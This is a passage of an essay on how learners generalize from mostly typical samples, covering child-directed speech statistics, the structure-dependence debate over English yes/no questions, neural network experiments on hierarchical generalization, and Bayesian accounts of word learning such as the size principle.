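In 2003 Thea Cameron-Faulkner, Elena Lieven and Michael Tomasello analysed about 1,400 utterances from each of 12 English-speaking mothers talking to their young children. Questions made up about 32% of the total, fragments such as "over there" 20%, sentences built around the verb "to be" 15%, and imperatives 9%. *Lexically Restricted Utterances in Russian, German, and English Child-Directed Speech* (Stoll, Abbot-Smith and Lieven, 2009) reports that these together accounted for 76% of what the children heard. The rest were ordinary statements and sentences with more than one clause. Only about 15% of all the utterances had a subject, a verb and an object in that order.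 Earlier studies, including one by Elissa Newport, Henry Gleitman and Lila Gleitman in 1977, had also found a mixture of constructions.

The figure depends partly on how one counts. A sentence like "That's a dog" also has a noun-like word, a verb and a noun, so Fodor might want to include sentences with "to be", which would double the share to about 30%. He might also want to leave out fragments. Catherine Snow, who made early measurements of mothers' speech, counted a phrase as an utterance if it had a complete intonation pattern, even though it often wasn't a complete sentence in traditional grammar. Both changes together would raise the share to about 38%, still well under half.

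Real mistakes are much rarer. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, used recordings of what adults said to an American boy called Adam between the ages of two and five. They classed 443 of 25,755 sentences (1.7%) as ungrammatical, and each ungrammatical pattern occurred fewer than ten times. A child who believed S → NVN would have to dismiss most of what he heard as mistakes, including patterns his mother used every day, while a child with the grammar of English would have to dismiss about one sentence in sixty. Fodor is right that a single exception proves little, but a learner who notices how often exceptions occur, and whether the same ones recur, has good evidence against the narrow rule.

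So the example doesn't work as Fodor states it, but it can be repaired. He allows for "some fairly simple elaboration" of the rule, and a grammar of short statements, short questions and commands would fit nearly everything a two-year-old hears. Mothers also begin most of their utterances with a small set of openings, which Fodor doesn't mention. Stoll and colleagues looked for "frames", defined as openings of one to three words that a mother used at least four times in about 1,400 utterances, such as "That's a" or "Do you want". English-speaking mothers used 143 frames on average, and these began 86% of their utterances. German mothers used 97, which began 80%. Even Russian mothers began 70% of their utterances with 78 frames, although Russian grammar in principle allows the words of "I saw my brother" in all 24 orders.

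A child could conclude from this that English questions start with one of a few dozen set phrases. Some evidence suggests that children think something like this for a while. Stoll and colleagues cite an experiment in which four-year-olds put the verb in the wrong place much more often when a question should have begun "What do" than when it should have begun "What does". A child who had one general rule for all such questions should have found them about equally easy. If children start with patterns tied to particular words, Fodor's law describes where they end up, and they may go through quite a few narrower hypotheses first.

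### A rule that children rarely hear in use

Linguists have argued most about a case where the sample really does seem to leave the rule open. English speakers can turn "The boy is smiling" into "Is the boy smiling?" The word "is" here is an auxiliary, a class of helping verbs that also includes "can" and "will". At least two rules would explain this pair of sentences:

- Move the first auxiliary to the front.
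- Move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The two rules give different results for "The boy who is smiling is happy". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", which no adult would say. Moving the auxiliary of the main clause produces "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Linguists call the second rule structure-dependent because it requires treating "the boy who is smiling" as a single unit. The first is called linear because it requires only the order of the words.

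This case differs slightly from Fodor's puzzle because both rules apply to every question, so neither is limited to typical ones. A narrow hypothesis in Fodor's sense would be that people can form questions only from sentences with one auxiliary. A child who believed that couldn't ask about the boy who is smiling. The case is still relevant because children go beyond simple questions, and nearly all the questions they hear fit both rules.

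Researchers agree that the decisive questions are rare, but their estimates of how rare vary widely. In *Teaching the unlearnable*, Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020) cite a search of about three million utterances to children that found only one yes/no question of this kind. Julie Legate and Charles Yang had earlier found that complex questions made up between 0.045% and 0.068% of sentences in two collections, which would mean more than a thousand in three million. They counted a wider class, including questions that start with words like "where". Such questions might help, since a child who hears "Where is the dog that you like?" learns that a long noun phrase can follow the auxiliary.

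Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with something that excludes the linear rule. In 1980 he suggested that the mind's notation for linguistic rules cannot express the property "leftmost". This would limit the hypothesis space. Children couldn't formulate the linear rule as a rule of grammar, so they would never need to consider and reject it.

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested this idea on thirty children aged three to five. The experimenter showed each child pictures and asked the child to question a Jabba the Hutt doll, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The prompt contains the statement but not the question, so the child has to work out the word order. About 40% of the children's questions were ungrammatical, with a rate of about 62% in the younger half and 20% in the older half.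 But no child produced the error that the linear rule predicts, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" The most common mistake was an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Crain and Nakayama concluded that children "unerringly" form structure-dependent hypotheses.

The extra auxiliary makes this result hard to interpret. A child who says "is" three times may have copied the second "is" to the front, as the structure-dependent rule requires, or the first, as the linear rule requires. We can't tell which, because the two words are identical. Children might also avoid "the boy who watching" simply because they never hear "who" directly before "watching". Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, point out that simple neural networks also avoid the error, by relying on which words tend to go together.

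They ran new experiments with older children, aged six and seven, using auxiliaries other than "is". Some children made the error that Crain and Nakayama never found, asking questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" Only about 65% of the questions were correct, so "unerringly" is too strong. But the children made the linear error only occasionally, so most of them are not following the linear rule. Neither experiment can show where their preference comes from, since even a three-year-old has heard three years of English.

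### Building long questions from familiar parts

Children might not need either rule if they could combine patterns they already know. From questions like "Is the bird cleaning?", a child could learn the pattern "Is [thing] [action]ing?" From phrases like "the cow who's small", the child could learn "the [thing] who's [property]". The second pattern describes a thing, so it can fill the [thing] slot in the first to give "Is the cow who's small cleaning?" Both parts occur in ordinary speech to children. In one set of recordings of twelve children, Ambridge and colleagues found about 1,300 questions of the simple type. Phrases like "the one that's lying down" were much rarer, with 17 examples of that exact form.

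To test the idea, they trained 122 children aged between four and six over five sessions, using bingo and guessing games with a talking toy dog. All the children practised simple questions. Half also practised phrases like "the bird who's happy", and the other half practised "the happy bird". If children build long questions by combining patterns, the first group should have produced more correct ones afterwards. In general it didn't, although it inserted extra auxiliaries by mistake less often and did better on the first question of the test.

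This is weak evidence against the proposal. Many of the children seem to have mastered such questions before the study began, which would leave the training little to add, but the researchers didn't test them beforehand to check. They also calculated that the experiment had only a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected.

Even if correct, the proposal would leave part of Fodor's puzzle unsolved. Children learn what fits the gap in "Is [thing] [action]ing?" mostly from short phrases like "the bird", so they could conclude that only short phrases fit. To ask about the crocodile who's hot, they have to assume that the gap can hold any description of a thing, even one much longer than those they have heard there.

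### Comparing whole grammars

Perfors and colleagues considered all the speech a child has to explain, instead of only the question rule, for which the child has almost no evidence. A grammar with phrases inside phrases may account for all of that speech better than one without, and a child who learned it would then form questions correctly.

They compared four types of grammar. A memorised list allows only the sentence patterns heard so far. A "one-state" grammar allows any kind of word to follow any other. A regular grammar builds sentences from left to right and has no units, such as noun phrases, that can be reused in different positions. A context-free grammar has such units, so one set of noun-phrase rules covers subjects, objects and the nouns after prepositions. Only this last type counts as hierarchical here.

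For a type of grammar *T*, a particular grammar *G* of that type, and a body of speech *D*, the score comes from Bayes' rule:

p(*G*, *T* | *D*) ∝ p(*D* | *G*) × p(*G* | *T*) × p(*T*)

Perfors and colleagues gave every type the same starting probability p(*T*), so the learner had no initial preference for hierarchy. The term p(*G* | *T*) is higher for simpler grammars. In their model, a grammar is generated by a series of choices, so one that takes more choices to specify is less probable. The term p(*D* | *G*) measures fit. A grammar's probability is divided among all the sentences it allows, so one that allows many sentences nobody has said gives less probability to those people did say.

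The speech came from the recordings of Adam. The researchers removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types of sentence, then replaced each word with its category, so that "the dog chased a ball" would become "determiner noun verb determiner noun". This left 21,671 sentences with 2,336 different patterns. The table shows how the best hand-written grammar of each type scored on those patterns. The scores are natural logarithms, so numbers closer to zero are better.

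| Grammar | Rules | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Any word after any other | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best regular grammar | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Best context-free grammar | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The list fits perfectly but is far too complex, while the one-state grammar is simple but fits badly. The context-free grammar fits slightly worse than the regular one because it allows more sentences that nobody said to Adam, but its simplicity more than makes up for this. It scores better by 101, which on this scale makes it more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the regular grammar. When a computer searched for improvements to the hand-written grammars, the gap grew to 311.

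The context-free grammars also produced the correct questions. Adam had heard "Eagles that are alive can fly", but the corpus contained no question of the form "Can eagles that are alive fly?" Both context-free grammars allowed this question and ruled out "Are eagles that alive can fly?" In these grammars, "eagles that are alive" is a noun phrase, and noun phrases can follow an auxiliary. The regular grammars allowed neither question.

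The results from smaller samples bear most directly on Fodor's puzzle. The memorised list scored best on a sample of only the eight patterns that occurred at least 500 times each, and the one-state grammar scored best on samples of 37 or 67 patterns. A context-free grammar scored best once the sample included all 268 patterns that occurred ten times or more. A sample of only the most common sentences therefore favoured the narrowest hypothesis, and the learner needed variety before it was reasonable to generalize correctly. Adam seems to have had enough variety early on. A context-free grammar already scored best on a single hour of conversation from when he was two years and three months old, though a real child of that age would first have to work out the word categories.

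### Has the built-in part only moved?

Perfors and colleagues built a lot into their learner. It could represent hierarchical grammars from the start, and they say explicitly that they are not explaining how a learner could acquire that ability. They also told it which words were nouns and which were verbs, and gave it a preference for simplicity and a particular way of measuring simplicity. The learner didn't have to search the vast number of possible grammars for good ones, because the researchers wrote most of the candidates by hand and used a computer to improve them.

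The result depends on how sentences are counted. The scores in the table count each sentence pattern once, however often adults used it. When the researchers counted every sentence separately, the result reversed, with the best regular grammar scoring −135,704 and the best context-free grammar −145,729. Repetition made the sample almost ten times as large without making it more varied, so fit counted for much more relative to simplicity. The context-free grammar was therefore penalized heavily for allowing many sentences that nobody had said.

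The right way to count depends on how the sample arose. If speakers build every sentence anew from their grammar, each one is a separate piece of evidence. If they often repeat stored phrases like "How's it going?", the repetitions are evidence about memory and habit more than about grammar. Perfors and colleagues built a model that allowed for both processes, and in an approximate search the context-free grammar again scored best, by −133,659 to −133,958. The learner's preference for the more general grammar therefore depended on a sampling assumption as well as on simplicity. The assumption is plausible, but nobody had shown that children make it. Perfors and colleagues suggest testing it by teaching people artificial languages and seeing whether repeated sentences affect the grammar they infer.

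A defender of innate grammar can reasonably say that the built-in part has only moved, from a rule about language into the hypothesis space, the measure of simplicity and the assumption about repetition. Perfors and colleagues partly accept this, saying that any account needs a powerful learning mechanism with a few general biases, a weaker one with stronger biases, or something in between. But the built-in part is also different in kind, because Chomsky's learner cannot formulate the linear rule, while theirs can represent both kinds of grammar and would have chosen differently if people had spoken to it differently. The ability to represent hierarchies may not be specific to language either, since people also use it to think about family trees and plans.

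Robert Berwick and Chomsky raise a different objection, that this kind of work misses the point of the original argument. They say linguists always assumed that sentences have hierarchical structure. A child could know this and still form questions by the linear rule of moving the first auxiliary, so the structure alone doesn't explain why rules use it. The grammars that Perfors and colleagues compared don't move words at all. Even the regular ones didn't produce the error that the linear rule predicts, so that rule wasn't really among the grammars compared. Berwick and Chomsky also note that these grammars don't capture the whole English auxiliary system. The study shows that speech to children contains plenty of evidence for phrases, but not that a learner would reject the linear rule if it were an option.

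Children may also have an easier task than either side assumes. Sloutsky (2010), in *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development*, introduces an argument by Nick Chater and Morten Christiansen that learning a language is unlike learning about the natural world. A physicist's guess can be wrong even if it seems natural and many people share it, but a child learning a language only needs to make the same guesses as everyone else. Earlier generations of children with the same biases have already shaped the language to suit those biases.

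As with Fodor's doorknobs, learners as a group can hardly be wrong. But Chater and Christiansen draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Fodor's about innateness, because they think the shared biases are older than language and not specific to it. Their argument explains why children's guesses match the language around them, but not why those guesses go so far beyond the sentences they have heard. If children had kept to the kinds of sentence they heard, they would have passed on a language with only those kinds, and their own children would have guessed correctly too.

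## Neural networks trained on ambiguous sentences

Researchers can control every sentence used to train a neural network, which they can't do for the sentences a child hears. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights slightly after each example so that the network would do a little better on that example. If every training example fits two rules, researchers can find the network's inductive bias by testing it on sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

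McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, applied this method to the rule for English yes/no questions. They wrote a miniature English with 75 words and trained networks either to repeat a statement or to turn it into a question. One kind of training example pairs "the newts do see my yak who does fly" with "do the newts see my yak who does fly?" Here "do" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary, so the linear rule (move the first auxiliary) and the structural rule (move the main clause's auxiliary) produce the same question.

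In the test sentences, the extra clause is inside the subject, as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". The structural rule gives "do the newts who don't fly see my yak?", and the linear rule gives "don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" The networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues mainly checked whether the first word was "do" or "don't".

The training data included statements like the test sentence, but the networks only had to repeat them. The sample therefore contained untypical statements but no untypical questions, and this difference matters a great deal.

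### The effect of a network's design

Most of these networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary of it. A second network then writes the output from the summary. The recurrent types (simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs) differ in how they update the summary. Some versions also had attention, which lets the second network use specific parts of the input, selected by position or by content. A tree-structured network instead combines words into phrases, following a grammatical tree that the researchers supply.

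McCoy and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights. They also used a second task, changing past tense to present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the structural rule gives "swims", because the subject is "zebra", while a linear rule based on the nearest noun, "yaks", gives "swim". For some of the designs, the table shows the median share of test sentences on which the network followed the structural rule.

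| Design | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured, incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |

Two of the recurrent designs usually followed the structural rule for questions but never for tense, so they can't have had a general preference for sentence structure. Details with no obvious connection to grammar also affected the results. The stored values in an LSTM can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the network to count words. When McCoy and colleagues confined these values to a fixed range, an LSTM with attention by position improved from 5% to 43% on questions. Simple recurrent networks with attention by content scored anywhere from 17% to 90%, although they differed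 only in their random starting weights and the random order of their examples.

Only the network with correct trees followed the structural rule on both tasks. It also learned the linear rule for questions perfectly when the examples clearly supported that rule, so the trees biased it toward the structural rule without excluding the linear one. Marking the correct phrases with brackets in the input of an ordinary GRU had much less effect, giving 35% for questions and 0% for tense.

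McCoy and colleagues concluded that learners may need syntactic structure in their design to generalize as people do. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, from November 2025, suggests that they can do so without being given a correct syntax tree for every sentence. A stack is a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases nested inside other phrases. Some networks with stacks clearly preferred the structural rule for questions after training on plain strings of words with no phrases marked, although their design still favoured hierarchy.

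### Training on speech to children

A miniature language leaves out much of the evidence a child might use, so Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words that North American adults had said to children. They estimate that American children hear between 10 and 33 million words by the age of three. Networks trained on large collections of internet text had already done well on complex questions, but that text contained far more words and much longer sentences.

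The networks learned to predict each next word. Yedetore and colleagues then gave them six possible questions for each test statement and recorded which one they rated most probable. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", three of the six were:

- "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" This is correct, and questions of this form came first in 12% of cases for LSTMs and 6% for transformers.
- "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" This form was the most popular, with 39% and 31%.
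- "Has the dog who seen a boy did try?" The linear rule produces this form, which came first only 1% of the time for both.

Yedetore and colleagues describe the networks as generalizing in a more linear than structural way. This description fits the first word, since about 60% of the LSTMs' choices and 57% of the transformers' began with the first auxiliary. But the networks almost never chose the full question that the linear rule predicts. A likely reason is that "who seen" is a very improbable pair of words, like "who watching" in Crain and Nakayama's study.

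In a second experiment, closer to the usual statement of the rule, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the recordings. On new pairs from the same source, the networks nearly always produced the right first word. On sentences where the rules disagree, their output matched the linear rule more often than the structural one. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually put the same word first regardless of where it appeared in the statement. Perfors and colleagues' learner couldn't have formed a hypothesis about particular words, because its input contained only word categories.

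Perfors and colleagues argued that a child could work out the question rule from the structure of the language as a whole. Training on all the recorded speech before the question task made LSTMs slightly more likely to follow the structural rule and transformers less likely. The speech may contain evidence for phrases, but these networks didn't use it to form questions.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports better results than earlier work. Transformers trained on about as much language as a child encounters partly learned several rules of this kind, but still needed more data than people do. Adding direct evidence for the rules, or text written for adults, made little difference. Building in preferences inspired by human cognition improved the networks' grammar overall but not their performance on these rules.

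### Longer training and a different objective

Some early negative results depended on when researchers stopped training. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank found that transformers strongly preferred linear rules on artificial data, but they had stopped training the networks once performance on ordinary sentences no longer improved. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained theirs far beyond that point. Average accuracy on the sentences where the rules disagree rose from below 40% to nearly 90% for questions, and from below 50% to nearly 80% for tense. Transformers with very few or very many layers usually failed, while most of those in between succeeded.

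The training examples stayed the same throughout, and the networks got ordinary sentences right before they began to follow the structural rule. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same design depending on when they stopped training. Yedetore and colleagues' networks might also have done better with more training, although success on a miniature language doesn't guarantee this.

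Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, identified another cause, the training objective, which is the quantity a network is trained to improve. McCoy and colleagues scored their networks only on the output sentence, whereas a network trained by language modelling must predict every word, including those of the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling consistently led transformers to the structural rule. For English questions, these transformers averaged about 75% over five runs, some of which reached 100%. Language modelling also led a GRU without any trees to follow the structural rule for questions, so McCoy and colleagues' results for recurrent networks were partly due to the objective as well as the design.

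Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. The linear rule looks simpler if the only task is to choose the first word of a question. But a learner that predicts whole sentences must also track which verb goes with which noun, and a grammar with phrases may be the simplest way to do both. Ahuja and colleagues scored artificial grammars using Perfors and colleagues' method and found that transformers tended to generalize structurally when the grammar with phrases scored better. In one case where a grammar without phrases scored better, the transformers didn't learn the structural rule.

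The language modelling objective also resembles a sampling assumption. It rewards a network for matching how often sentences occur, so it penalizes the network for giving probability to statements nobody makes. In Perfors and colleagues' model, the same penalty counted against grammars that allowed too much. A network trained only to convert statements into questions receives no such penalty for the statements.

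It may be impossible to say which rule a network has learned. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that chose the correct first word for 30% of the test sentences. They switched off selected attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the network draws on. With one set of heads left on, the network scored 100% on the test sentences. With another set, it scored 0% but still handled ordinary questions perfectly. They could find both sets through most of the training. After they added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule, they could no longer find a set that followed the linear rule.

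### When simple sentences dominate the sample

The experiments closest to Fodor's puzzle vary how much of the sample is simple. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept all the training questions ambiguous and changed only the statements the network had to repeat. Some statements had an extra clause at the end, like the one about the yak that flies. Others had a clause inside the subject, like the one about the newts that don't fly. Linguists call this centre embedding, because the clause separates the subject from its verb.

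Qin and colleagues trained transformers from 50 random starts on each sample. None of the 50 learned the structural rule when the statements contained no centre embedding, but the models strongly favoured it when every statement had centre embedding. Training the models to repeat these statements was enough to change how they formed questions, even though the training data had no examples of such statements being turned into questions.

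The most informative sample had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, with centre embedding in only 1% of the statements. Networks trained on it consistently scored 0% on the test, because they had all adopted the linear rule. Without the centre-embedded statements, accuracy rose to about 25%, which is what random guessing among four auxiliaries would give. So a few untypical sentences led the networks to adopt a general rule, but one that suited the simple sentences. When almost all the statements were centre-embedded, including even 1% of simple ones made the networks noticeably less likely to adopt the structural rule.

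Some training sets for the tense task included sentences with centre embedding. When these made up 5% of the training examples, most networks did worse than chance on simple test sentences where the nearest noun was misleading. As the share rose to 50%, most learned the structural rule.

Variety mattered separately from complexity. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the structural rule only to structures they had seen or closely related ones. With between five and twenty, many training runs switched back and forth between rules. With at least fifty, the networks reliably settled on the structural rule. Variety had a similar effect on Perfors and colleagues' learner.

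These networks don't obey Fodor's law. They learned the shortcut when simple sentences dominated their training, and the rule that works for all sentences when untypical ones were plentiful. Mothers also speak to their children mostly in simple sentences, yet children seldom make the linear error. Either children have a preference that these networks lack, or children use evidence other than strings of words. The exact percentages come from an artificial language with 72 words, and there is no reason to expect the same thresholds in English.

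### Carrying a preference over from other languages

Repeating statements affected how Qin and colleagues' networks formed questions, so a preference for structure can come from related experience. How well that preference transfers seems to depend on how similar the materials are. When McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on unambiguous questions together with ambiguous tense changes, its score for tense rose only from 4% to 17%. Adding auxiliaries to the tense sentences, to make them more like the questions, raised the score to 99%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the network had simply learned verb agreement from the question examples.

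Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested transfer between real languages. They trained a transformer first on one language, with or without sentences that reveal structural agreement, and then on English text with such sentences removed. They then tested whether the network preferred "Dogs on the donkey play" to "Dogs on the donkey plays". On their main set of test sentences, where guessing gives 50%, including those sentences in the first language raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when that language was also English, 1.7 points when it was German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese.

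The benefit depended on shared vocabulary. It disappeared when Yamaguchi and colleagues used English twice but gave its words different internal codes the second time. The networks had apparently learned about particular words more than they had learned to expect structure in languages generally. Kemp and colleagues' work suggests that children might learn from early words and sentences what to expect of later ones. If they do, they must be able to apply that expectation to new words.

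McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, set out to give a network a preference of their choosing. They began with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any data, over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a pattern, such as an A followed by one or more Cs and then an F or a B. The prior favours patterns that combine only a few basic operations. McCoy and Griffiths then used meta-learning, in which a network practises learning many tasks so that it will learn new ones faster:

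1. Draw a language from the prior, and two sets of strings from the language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the first set.
3. Test the copy on the second set.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.
5. Repeat with another language, 25,000 times in all.

The resulting LSTM learned 56 test languages from about as few examples as a Bayesian program that used an explicit prior. An LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The two LSTMs had the same design and learned each test language by the same procedure, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

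The network could also learn from English, which was too complex for the Bayesian program. In a 2023 version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths report that the prior gave the network only a tiny advantage after training on all 8.5 million words of speech to children. The advantage was larger with less data. The network was also generally better at phrases nested several levels deep, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", possibly because the prior included an operation for repeating a pattern.

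Two later papers dispute that the network acquired a prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that practice on a single well-chosen language could help as much as practice on 5,000. They think meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple languages. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that favourable starting weights aren't a prior, because nothing in the later training holds the network to them. When they trained McCoy and Griffiths's network for longer on each language, it increasingly fitted the training strings at the expense of new ones.

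Well and colleagues also tested the language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network could correctly predict where a string should end only up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule for any number. McCoy and Griffiths's own measure used only the 25 most frequent strings, on which the network scored perfectly. Like testing a child only on typical dogs, this doesn't show whether the learner has the general concept.

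These objections are strong evidence that the network didn't acquire the intended prior, but its starting weights still changed what it learned from a given sample. A preference can therefore vary while the architecture stays the same. Preference and architecture aren't fully independent, though, because McCoy and Griffiths found that the method worked less well on transformers. The network had its bias before it saw any of the test language, but the bias came from practice on thousands of other languages, so whether to call it built-in or learned depends on which experience counts as relevant.

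### Conclusions about children

A successful simulation can show that a certain kind of learner doesn't need a particular bias. The GRU that learned the structural rule, for example, shows that a recurrent network can learn it without a tree-structured design. But it doesn't show that children learn the same way. Ahuja and colleagues' networks trained on 100,000 examples 24 times each, and half of those examples were statements that the networks had to repeat, many with the structure that the questions lacked. To show that a child could learn the rule without an innate preference for structure, a simulation would need input much more like a child's.

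A failed simulation is evidence only that the network's biases weren't enough, given its input and training. Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour an innate preference for hierarchy, since LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of word sequences available. They acknowledge that other general-purpose learners might succeed, and that their text came without intonation, meaning or visual context. Pauses and changes of pitch might help a child to hear that "the boy who is smiling" is one phrase.

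Success is also hard to recognise. Yedetore and colleagues warn that a network could pass their tests by using a shortcut that the test sentences don't rule out, so they recommend examining its internal workings as well. Even a network that had learned the structural rule, and made the same mistakes as children while learning it, would show only that its bias was sufficient, because several different biases might produce the same behaviour. McCoy and Griffiths propose giving different candidate biases to otherwise identical networks, training them all on what children hear, and seeing which network learns most like a child. For that to work, researchers would need to be sure that each network had acquired the bias they meant to give it.

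## Dalmatians, a blowfish and the reach of a new word

Word-learning experiments are closer than simulations to the case of the child with the three dogs because the learners are people, and the experimenter still controls every example. A participant sees one or more objects with an invented name, such as "fep", and then picks out the other feps. People's choices depend on what the examples had in common, how many there were, who chose them and how typical they looked. Bayes' rule helps explain why a reasonable learner might take all of this into account.

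### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. For a hypothesis *h* about what a word covers, and a set of examples *X*, it is

p(*h* | *X*) = p(*X* | *h*) × p(*h*) / p(*X*)

The prior, p(*h*), is the learner's confidence in a hypothesis before seeing the examples. The likelihood, p(*X* | *h*), is the probability of getting those examples if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, p(*h* | *X*), is the learner's confidence in the hypothesis after seeing them. Since p(*X*) is the same for every hypothesis, it cancels out when a learner compares two of them, so the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

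The likelihood depends on how the learner thinks the examples arose. Suppose someone draws them at random from everything the word covers. If the category has *s* members, each has a 1/*s* chance of coming up on each draw, so the likelihood of *n* examples is (1/*s*)ⁿ, or zero if any of them falls outside the category. The size principle is that, among categories containing all the examples, smaller ones give a higher likelihood, and this advantage multiplies with every example.

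To take a simple case, suppose that a tenth of all dogs are Dalmatians, and that a learner starts out thinking that "fep" is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". A randomly drawn fep is ten times as likely to be any particular Dalmatian if the word covers only Dalmatians. Each Dalmatian therefore divides the odds for "dog" by ten:

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for "dog" |
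| 1 | 2 to 1 for "dog" |
| 2 | 5 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |
| 3 | 50 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |

These examples are consistent with the hypothesis that feps are dogs, but they count against it because drawing only Dalmatians from all dogs would be a strange coincidence. Psychologists call the resulting shift to a narrower meaning the suspicious-coincidence effect.

A stronger preference for "dog" only delays the shift. A learner who started at a million to one in favour of "dog" would be undecided after six Dalmatians and would favour "Dalmatian" by 10 to 1 after the seventh. The same reasoning applies to the hypothesis that a word covers only typical dogs. Enough typical examples drawn at random will outweigh any fixed preference for the general hypothesis, unless the learner can't represent the narrow one at all, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

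Typical dogs are a much larger category than Dalmatians, though, so the evidence would build up slowly. If 80% of dogs are typical, each typical one favours the narrow hypothesis by only 1.25 to 1, and it takes 14 in a row to overturn a 20 to 1 preference for the broad one. If "dog" covers all dogs, a child who meets them at random has only about a 4% chance of such a run. An untypical dog will probably turn up first, and hearing someone call it "dog" would rule out the narrow hypothesis. The size principle is therefore unlikely to mislead a child whose sample is random, but it could if adults pick out typical dogs and the child takes them for a random sample.

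Examples can rule out a meaning that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. As Jenkins (2015) points out, no number of Labradors can prove that "fep" doesn't mean "dog", because the other dogs may not have come up yet. Under an older proposal, the subset principle, learners avoid this problem by always choosing the smallest category that fits. Xu and Tenenbaum reply that this is far too conservative for a single example, after which people often choose a broader meaning. Under the size principle, a learner can start with a broad meaning and narrow it later without being corrected.

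However, the size principle makes prior preferences more necessary. Xu and Tenenbaum note that if every possible set of objects had the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples. In the earlier case of the retriever, the German shepherd, the Pekinese and the cat, a learner with no bias who had heard that the first two were dogs gave the Pekinese a one-half chance of being a dog. If the learner also assumes that the retriever and the shepherd were random draws from the dogs, the chance falls to about a third.

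### When a few of the examples are odd

Fodor's claim is about samples that are *mainly* typical. Even one odd dog would refute the hypothesis that "dog" covers only typical dogs, unless the learner treated it as someone's mistake. Suppose there are ten kinds of dog, five typical and five odd, and a child hears people say "dog" of 18 typical dogs and 2 odd ones. The child might consider three explanations:

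| Explanation | Share of typical examples it predicts | Probability of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" covers only typical kinds, and 5% of uses are mistakes about odd dogs | 95% | 0.95¹⁸ × 0.05² ≈ 0.00099 |
| "Dog" covers all ten kinds, which come up equally often | 50% | 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095 |
| "Dog" covers all ten kinds, but typical ones come up 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0015 |

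The evidence favours the narrow hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1 over the general hypothesis with even sampling. A child who started with a 20 to 1 preference for the general hypothesis would still favour the narrow one by about 50 to 1. The two odd dogs would look like mistakes, because even sampling from a general category should have produced about ten of them.

The result is very different if the child expects typical dogs to come up more often. The general hypothesis then beats the narrow one by only about 1.5 to 1, because the two predict nearly the same sample. With 19 typical dogs and 1 odd one, the narrow hypothesis would be slightly ahead. Even 100 dogs in the original proportions would favour the general hypothesis by only about 8 to 1.

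These figures slightly overstate the support for the narrow hypothesis, because people also make mistakes about other animals, such as foxes and wolves. If half of all mistakes were about other animals, the evidence would favor the general hypothesis by about 6 to 1. A moderate preference could still outweigh that.

So Fodor is right that a sample like this may not settle the question, and that something else must. A child with a 20 to 1 preference for the general hypothesis, or with the opposite preference, would keep it after seeing the sample. But a preference can settle the question only in combination with a suitable sampling assumption. There is some evidence that people expect categories to cluster around a centre.

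### One example or three

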